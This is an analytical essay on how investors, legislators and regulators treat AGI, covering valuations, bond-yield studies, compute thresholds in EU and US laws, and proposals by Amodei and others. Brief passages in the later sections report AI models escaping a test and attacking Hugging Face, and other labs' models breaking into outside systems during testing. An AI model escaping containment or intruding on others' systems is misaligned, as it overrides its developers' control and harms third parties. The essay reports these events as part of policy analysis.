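Investors may be paying for a chance that a lab builds something far more profitable than any existing company, or they may expect the labs to sell much more of what they already sell. The "deep hype" account of AGI rests on something like the first explanation, with the payoff always a little out of reach.

Ordinary growth alone could justify these prices. Suppose OpenAI's revenue rises from $50 billion to $500 billion in six years, or about 47% a year. If it keeps a quarter of that revenue as profit and investors then pay 20 times profit, it will be worth $2.5 trillion. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year could pay about $1.27 trillion today, which is almost exactly the November price. The assumed growth rate is high, but Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing.

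However, a company that earned $500 billion a year from AI would probably be doing a lot of work that people do now. That growth might itself count as the arrival of AGI under the Charter's economic definition. The two explanations are clearly separate only if AGI means a kind of mind, or something well beyond a very successful product.

Price movements could help show whether investors are paying for ordinary growth or for AGI. If they are paying for ordinary growth, news about sales and costs should matter most. If they are paying for AGI, a leap in ability should raise the price even when it brings in no new customers. There is some evidence that sales matter. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% after the third-quarter figures. According to sources cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead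 Of Anthropic's IPO*, OpenAI also hurried to finish its funding round before Anthropic's listing, partly to avoid direct comparison with Anthropic's accounts, which suggests that it expected investors to look at them.

OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between June and November, a period that included Brockman's remark about AGI. But OpenAI said its annualized revenue reached $50 billion after it released Astra, the same model that prompted the remark, so the rise can't be attributed to the AGI claim alone. A cleaner test would be an investment conditional on AGI arriving. Amazon's conditional $35 billion may have come close, but Amazon paid before the condition was met.

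Technology companies' spending is another clue to what they expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, which forecasters expected to double in 2026. They argue that the firms would be risking bankruptcy if they did not expect profits to grow to match. Using a model of the economy with rare productivity booms, they estimate that justifying the spending would take a boom that added a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. The low end would be a healthy boom of a fairly familiar kind, while the high end would be unlike anything in a modern rich economy. The method also assumes that the firms' managers are right about their own prospects, which is part of what we want to know.

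On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. It has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its shareholders are therefore also betting on very rapid progress, whether or not they call the result AGI.

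### A worked valuation

A simple formula shows why a price can't reveal what investors think about AGI:

**valuation = value without AGI + (chance of AGI × extra value AGI would bring shareholders)**

Suppose investors value an imaginary company at $1.2 trillion, and that AGI, defined as a profitable substitute for workers, would add $2 trillion to its value in today's money, while superintelligence would add $20 trillion. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate the chance of AGI that would justify the price.

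| Value without AGI | Part of the price that AGI must explain | Implied chance, if AGI is a worker substitute | Implied chance, if AGI is superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $800 billion | 40% | 4% |
| $800 billion | $400 billion | 20% | 2% |
| $1.1 trillion | $100 billion | 5% | 0.5% |

The $1.2 trillion is consistent with either a 40% or a 0.5% chance of AGI. Changing only the definition of AGI changes the implied probability tenfold. An investor who sees a 20% chance of a worker substitute and one who sees a 2% chance of superintelligence would pay the same price, without needing to know that they define AGI differently.

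Under its old contract, Microsoft had to care how AGI was defined, but shareholders receive a portion of whatever the company earns, regardless of the definition. A lab could therefore probably define AGI without losing many investors, unless the definition exposed a plan they disliked. If that is right, the need to raise money is a weaker excuse for vagueness than it may seem.

The payoff from superintelligence is at least as uncertain as the chance of building it. A government might take control of the company that built it, competitors might copy the system, or the system might kill everyone. If shareholders expected to keep only a tenth of the $20 trillion, the implied chances in the last column would rise to match those for a worker substitute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly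 because they expect different results from very capable systems. They disagree less about how soon such systems will arrive.

### What the bond market shows

AGI could change the whole economy, so some economists have looked for signs of it in interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that both hope and fear about advanced AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer or kill them within ten years, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

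In its simplest form, the usual textbook formula sets the real interest rate equal to people's impatience, plus the yearly risk of extinction, plus the rate of economic growth. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everybody were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and they found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The periods overlap, as they acknowledge, so the data contain fewer independent observations than appear in the graphs. There are also no data on how bond markets behave before a period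 of 30% growth.

A post from early 2023 argued that because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Progress since then makes the second possibility look more likely than it did.

But low rates might not mean that investors doubt AGI. Chow and colleagues studied "transformative AI", which they define as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. A system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still add only a percentage point or two to annual growth if companies were slow to adopt it. An investor could be sure that AGI was coming and still have no reason to sell bonds.

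#### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measures how the yields on US government bonds, the returns investors accept for holding them, changed in the weeks before and after each of a series of major AI model releases. Interest rates change for many reasons, so the paper focuses on times when investors learned something about AI. It uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

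Yields on long-term bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with the releases moved to random dates within the same year. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4%, using a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. With 30 days on each side, it was 13%, which is not convincing by itself.

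The pattern was stronger when the releases were sorted by whether the forecast date for the first "general" AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and in the shorter window there was less than a 1% probability of such a result by chance. Yields showed no clear change around the 13 releases where the date moved later.

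Investors do seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predicted. Taken at face value, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of either catastrophe or limitless abundance. The second explanation would require the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome to have fallen by almost three percentage points over the 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

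In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while safe interest rates fall to nearly zero. The gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds may worry about their wages, with good reason, and save more. In an earlier model (Maresca, 2025), expectations of transformative AI push rates up. Both models may be sound, but together they show how much the predicted effect on interest rates depends on who receives the gains.

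Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that investors accept a lower return because AI-driven growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) casts more doubt on the finding, which Andrews and Farboodi first reported in July 2025. He added models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast of AGI closer and those that pushed it back, though he used an earlier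 and different set of releases. If investors were reacting to the approach of AGI, one would expect the forecast to matter more than the licence.

The choice of forecast is also a problem, because whether a release brought AGI closer depended on how the question defined AGI. To count as general AI in the Metaculus question, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi also checked a second question, on whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The 13 releases that counted as bad news on the first question were, on average, slightly good news on the second.

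#### Share prices and the September claim

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around model releases in either the S&P 500 index of large American companies or the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Shareholders may still be considering AGI, because its effects on share prices can offset each other. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today, and that fear of human extinction lowers share prices.

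No published study seems to have measured how share prices reacted to Brockman's claim in September 2026. This would be difficult to do well because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, and Brockman made the claim while launching a much better model. If Microsoft's or Nvidia's shares had jumped that day, we couldn't have known whether investors were responding to the claim or to the model.

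### What the companies tell investors

OpenAI said almost nothing about its business when it announced its confidential filing in June, which is normal. A rule limits what a company may say about a planned offering, and the similar notice that Anthropic (2026) published under it a week earlier gave no price or number of shares. But a company may keep describing its goals while it prepares to sell shares, as OpenAI did with Altman and Pachocki's plan for a "personal AGI".

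Investors couldn't compare the plan with OpenAI's accounts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that files confidentially can wait until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors to publish its documents. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told the Associated Press in April that "people are checking your balance sheet" once a company is public.

A coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, to demand fuller disclosure. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) sets out the coalition's concerns. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company's board through a special class of share, and could sell its 26% stake without losing that control. The foundation also has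 sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that OpenAI's articles of incorporation don't define. Meanwhile, the SEC was proposing to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

Aguilar and Bracy, who campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, overstate how unusual its structure is. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes a trust that has no financial stake in the company but can elect most of its directors. But Aguilar and Bracy are right about the undefined phrase. If the foundation delayed a profitable model, investors and directors might disagree about whether that was a safety decision, and the articles wouldn't settle it.

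On 13 September, ten days after Brockman's claim, The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) that the company was putting safety first. In June OpenAI had said that some of its plans would be easier as a private company, and by October Altman wanted to "get our feet under us". These reasons are compatible, because a private company can delay a model without worrying about its share price. Staying private also let OpenAI talk about an AGI era without yet publishing a detailed account of its finances and risks.

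In its S-1, Anthropic described its purpose as developing "advanced AI" responsibly and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Mowshowitz still thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Before the filing, Axios had suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some investors might pay less for a company with a legal duty to the public, but the shares sold above the proposed price range. Perhaps investors admired the mission, but they may also have expected it to cost them very little.

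#### Whether the law disciplines a loose claim

American securities law forbids both private and listed companies from misleading investors about important facts, but it is poorly suited to claims about AGI. To win a fraud case, an investor would generally have to show that a statement was false and that the speaker knew this or was reckless. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on, and they would probably see "Welcome to the AGI era" that way.

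Brockman's more specific remark, that AGI "might be about this model", was an opinion. In Omnicare, a 2015 case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If OpenAI put such a claim in a prospectus while its own tests showed Astra failing at most kinds of work, investors might have a case. Their case would be much stronger if OpenAI had first published a definition that Astra failed to meet. A cautious company therefore has a legal reason to leave AGI undefined or to keep it out of the prospectus.

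The SEC has punished exaggerated claims about AI when it could check them. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they didn't. The SEC only had to compare what the firms had told clients with what they were doing. If a company claimed to have reached AGI, the SEC would first have to establish what the company meant by the term.

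## Laws and policy documents: where AGI appears and what replaces it

OpenAI's legal duties didn't change when Greg Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that he thought the company had reached AGI. The laws that bind frontier labs in the European Union and California don't mention AGI. Legislators identified models by the computing used to train them, what they can do, or the harm they might cause. Official documents that mention AGI or superintelligence mainly set up committees or recommend spending.

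The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that no government had approved the new model, Astra. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The order expressly authorises no licences or permits. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers, so the public can't see the threshold. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, but only after they are on the market.

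### Laws that regulate models without naming AGI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition slightly resembles that of AGI, but it includes no comparison with human abilities, and the chatbots of 2023 easily met it.

Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

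The Commission can put a model in this group even if its training used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no such alternative. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety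 framework and follow it.

SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which a frontier model can pose without being good at most kinds of work. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

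New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its duties start on 1 January 2027.

The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that used the same figure, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the figure but imposes much lighter duties.

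### Texts that name AGI or superintelligence

The boldest official use of "AGI" is in the 2024 annual report of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, with long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission described AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and, in the same sentence, said they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

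These standards are very different, and an official running the programme would need to know which one applied before deciding what to buy or when to stop. The commission could leave this open because its recommendation was not binding.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee studies where AI is heading and prepares policy for systems more advanced than today's, including any that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act doesn't seem to contain a test for when a system has done either. The committee can work without one because it has to prepare before AGI arrives, and "approach" covers a wide range of systems.

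The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, includes both a verbal definition and a compute threshold. The bill would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. Officials would also have to prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

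Under the bill, a superintelligence must be able to work autonomously for long periods and to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It must also potentially be able to improve itself in ways that could escape human control. Matching human performance across most tasks is roughly what most people call AGI, so "superintelligence" in this bill may be a lower standard than "AGI" in the commission's report.

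However, developers' duties under the bill depend on training compute rather than that definition. They apply to an "advanced" system, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On this wording, a developer that built a superintelligence with 9 × 10^25 operations wouldn't have to submit it for evaluation.

By autumn 2026 the White House was also using the stronger term, "superintelligence". In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The administration also produced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The term mainly signals how seriously the government takes the subject. A task force can start work without defining superintelligence, and the recommendation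 to admit evaluators applies to the systems companies have now.

#### What Chinese officials mean by "general AI"

Chinese policy documents use *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for paying attention to its development and guarding against its risks. The following month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it, with sections on computing power, data and applications. One heading refers to "large models and other" such technologies. The term evidently covered systems that companies already had, so "general-purpose AI" is probably the better translation there.

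China's binding rules are narrower. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that produce text, images and other content for the public. The national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption and sets a target of more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. An American reader who translates every mention of "general AI" as AGI could mistake documents about chatbots and factories for evidence of a race to superintelligence. Such a race may still exist, since several Chinese companies say openly that they are pursuing AGI.

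### Precise rules and flexible standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts or officials decide afterwards what a standard required.

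Lawmakers do most of the work on a rule when they write it, but officials and courts have to work out what a standard requires each time they apply it. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for situations that recur often in much the same form, such as speeding. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the models differ greatly from one year to the next, so by his reasoning a standard looks better.

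Courts would struggle to apply a law that depended on whether a machine is AGI. They can decide whether a driver took reasonable care because they have seen many drivers, but they have no such experience with AGI and, as with the Microsoft contract, couldn't count on specialists to agree. A compute threshold avoids this problem. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can find out whether the law applies.

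The drawback is that rules go out of date, because a legislature that takes two years to change a number will usually be using an old one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

In the AI Act, the EU combines the two approaches. Developers can check whether a model reaches the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission can use its judgment to catch models that the threshold misses. The standard of "high-impact capabilities" also rises as AI improves, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But this makes it an odd measure of danger, since a model that could help someone build a weapon last year still can after better models appear, even though it no longer matches the most advanced.

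### What the 10^26 threshold misses

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is a good reason for lawmakers to reconsider their compute threshold.

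backslashN (2026) noted the next day, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the total includes reinforcement learning. This matters because California also counts reinforcement learning. The word "most" matters too, because Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on the same post, pointed out.

A hypothetical model is among the best in the world, comes from a company with billions in revenue, and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

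| Law or proposal | Would it cover the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | It used five times the EU threshold |
| California's SB 53 | No | It used half the threshold, and no official can add it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Same threshold as California |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Same threshold, whatever the model can do |
| June 2026 executive order | Perhaps | It depends on classified benchmarks, and taking part is voluntary |

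Under California's SB 53, the company wouldn't have to publish a report when it released this model or tell the state about a safety incident involving it. If the company had also trained a larger model, it would still need to publish a safety framework, but that framework would have to cover only its frontier models. If all its models were below the threshold, it would have none of these duties, whatever its revenue, because the $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model. Even if the model escaped its developer's control and caused $1 billion of damage, this wouldn't fall under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is also limited to frontier models.

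The company could still be sued for negligence or punished for deceiving customers, and it might publish the same reports voluntarily. In Europe it would have all the duties for systemic risk. If it got the same performance from 9 × 10^24 operations, the EU would no longer presume that the model posed a systemic risk, but the model could still qualify based on its capabilities.

Because the threshold is fixed, it will probably miss more models each year, including increasingly capable ones. In 2024 researchers connected with Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. A developer that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 could get the same performance in late 2026 with about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold.

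#### Whether a lower number would work

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said in October that a bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. He objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In late November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to build leading models.

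Kaplan's disclosure four days later undermines that comparison. Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and some of them advanced the frontier. A threshold near 10^27 FLOP would exempt them all.

But Sacks has a point about smaller companies. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups could afford that. Legislators could use a revenue test to exempt small companies, as California does for its heaviest duties, though a small company could still build something dangerous.

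A law can also cover models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted such models as frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. This would cover one common way to build a capable model with little computing, but not another, which is to find a better algorithm.

California will have to consider these options soon, because SB 53 requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the choices could matter well beyond the state. New York has already copied California's number, and other states may do the same.

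#### Measuring the model instead

Kaplan was writing about a different proposal, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made in November. Pachocki suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A lab would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so limits based on it wouldn't go out of date as quickly as the 10^26 threshold.

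Loss is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of Kaplan's figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A law based on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more capable model. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety problems.

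Anthropic prefers a combination of measures, including what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it contributes to building its successor. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how the company divides its computing between uses. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations, but the company holds most of the data, so a regulator would need access to the lab to check them.

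Tests of capability are also becoming less reliable as lawmakers come to need them more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported in November that AI research abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A compute threshold may therefore still be useful as an easy first filter, as long as it isn't the only one.

### Does talk of AGI distract lawmakers?

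Critics of the AI industry think the term AGI has done harm even where it appears in no statute. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will cure diseases and solve climate change, almost any sacrifice made to build it seems justified. If someone is bound to build it soon, governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects people's jobs, benefits and privacy. The institute says warnings of catastrophe have a similar effect, because they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

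Hanna and Bender note that at the White House launch of Stargate, a huge data centre project, in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They say such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed that May. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have had little part in discussions of AGI, although most definitions are about replacing workers.

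Some of this criticism is out of date. The AI Now Institute described the AI models of the time as shallow and dismissed FrontierMath as a narrow test with a grand name. Models have since solved almost all of that test's problems and proved major open conjectures. But the complaint about distraction doesn't depend on AI being weak. Worrying about superintelligence could lead lawmakers to neglect unfair hiring software, even if the worry is justified.

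Others reply that talk of AGI drew lawmakers' attention to severe risks they might otherwise have missed. Both sides make claims about what influenced legislators, and some evidence is available to test those claims.

#### Evidence of influence

The ban on state regulation is a poor example for the critics. The House text covers AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and doesn't mention AGI. The ban's supporters mostly talked about competition with China and a confusing patchwork of state laws. Dario Amodei, one of its best-known opponents, expects extremely powerful AI very soon and concluded from this that states must be free to act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

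The US–China commission's report is better evidence for the critics' view, because the commission used AGI directly as a reason to spend public money on AI companies. The report also fits the complaint about racing, because critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out at the time that the commission offered little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI.

Hearing records show that the idea of AGI also led some legislators towards stricter rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee, chaired by Blumenthal with Hawley as its senior Republican, that the government should license the most capable models. The two senators proposed a licensing scheme that September and their evaluation bill two years later. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". The records don't show whether these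 legislators would have acted without the idea of AGI.

American lobbying records don't reveal whether lobbyists mentioned AGI, because lobbyists must disclose the bills and subjects they worked on, such as "SB 53" or "AI safety", but not the arguments they used. Some of those arguments appear in leaked and published documents. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk by default, arguing that they weren't high-risk by themselves. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, largely citing competition with China. In both cases OpenAI sought lighter rules using fairly ordinary arguments that didn't depend on AGI.

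The best experimental evidence concerns the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news about AI's existential risks to some of their 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The result may not carry over to legislators, who have limited time to act on both kinds of risk. Still, California addressed both in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 in September and a law protecting users of companion chatbots two weeks later.

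If talk of AGI draws attention away from present harms, the effect isn't obvious in the laws legislators passed. It could be stronger in decisions that leave fewer traces, such as which witnesses a committee invites or which bills never get a hearing. Nobody seems to have compared the text of hearings and bills over time in a way that would show this.

Accidents may influence legislation more than promises or warnings do. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). That month Representative Lori Trahan updated her federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include recursive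 self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a category of catastrophic risk. This danger is more specific than AGI, and it became prominent because of evidence that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 are a good test of whether strong rules need the term AGI. He listed five elements that any AI law should have, and none of them depends on AGI. Federal legislation had largely stalled at the time, but Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

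The first three are duties for companies that build frontier models. The companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new model or using it internally, submit it to mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These duties would apply to every new model, without anyone first having to decide that a historic milestone had been reached.

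Amodei would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". This test is a pure standard, and he wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is still too weak.

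The fourth element is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that self-improvement is a spectrum, though people often treat it as either happening or not. At one end, AI has written routine code for labs for years; at the other, a system that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding doesn't exist yet. Amodei would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one, rather than define the exact point at which self-improvement becomes dangerous. An agency could lengthen the period.

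This avoids one definition but requires another, of the "significantly greater capabilities" that would trigger the wait. A company could release many small upgrades that each fell short of that threshold. Six upgrades of 5% each compound to a 34% improvement. Lifland estimates that even if the wait applied to every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

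The last element concerns the pace of the frontier as a whole. As Lifland quotes him, Amodei favours blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Somebody would have to choose those thresholds and test for them, and METR finds that kind of measurement increasingly difficult. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could count. So people who agree that development should slow down, and who see no need for the word AGI in a statute, still disagree about whether to use rules or standards.

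Amodei would also keep ordinary liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. Liability would partly fill the gap that compute thresholds leave, since a court can consider whether a company was careless with a model of any size. But it mostly works after the harm has happened, so it does little to help if the harm is a catastrophe.

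None of this would have much effect without penalties. In an earlier essay, Amodei had proposed independent evaluators and compared them to bank regulators. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have influence only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. The November proposals partly address this objection, because they would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. Until Congress passes such a law, labs can let evaluators in voluntarily and dismiss them at any time.

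## Safety promises that depend on AGI itself

No law controls the pace of frontier AI, so the public has to rely largely on the labs' promises. OpenAI made one of the most demanding promises in its 2018 Charter, pledging to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A rival arguably meets this condition now, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it agrees.

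### The terms of the pledge

OpenAI didn't explain what would make a project "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that the project shares OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Someone applying it could judge a rival by its stated purpose, by who controls it, or by how it behaves. Almost every lab would qualify on stated purpose, since nearly all claim to want to help humanity, but a strict test of commercial motives might exclude them all, including OpenAI.

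"Safety-conscious" is easier to judge because there is evidence of how a project behaves, but OpenAI set no standard for it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organisations' systems during testing, though it considers OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face the most serious case. Anthropic would fail a standard that required a clean record, but it may well pass one that only required a project to be more careful than OpenAI.

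OpenAI gave a tentative example of "close", writing that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Estimating those odds would require knowing about a rival's unreleased models, which the rival has good reason to hide.

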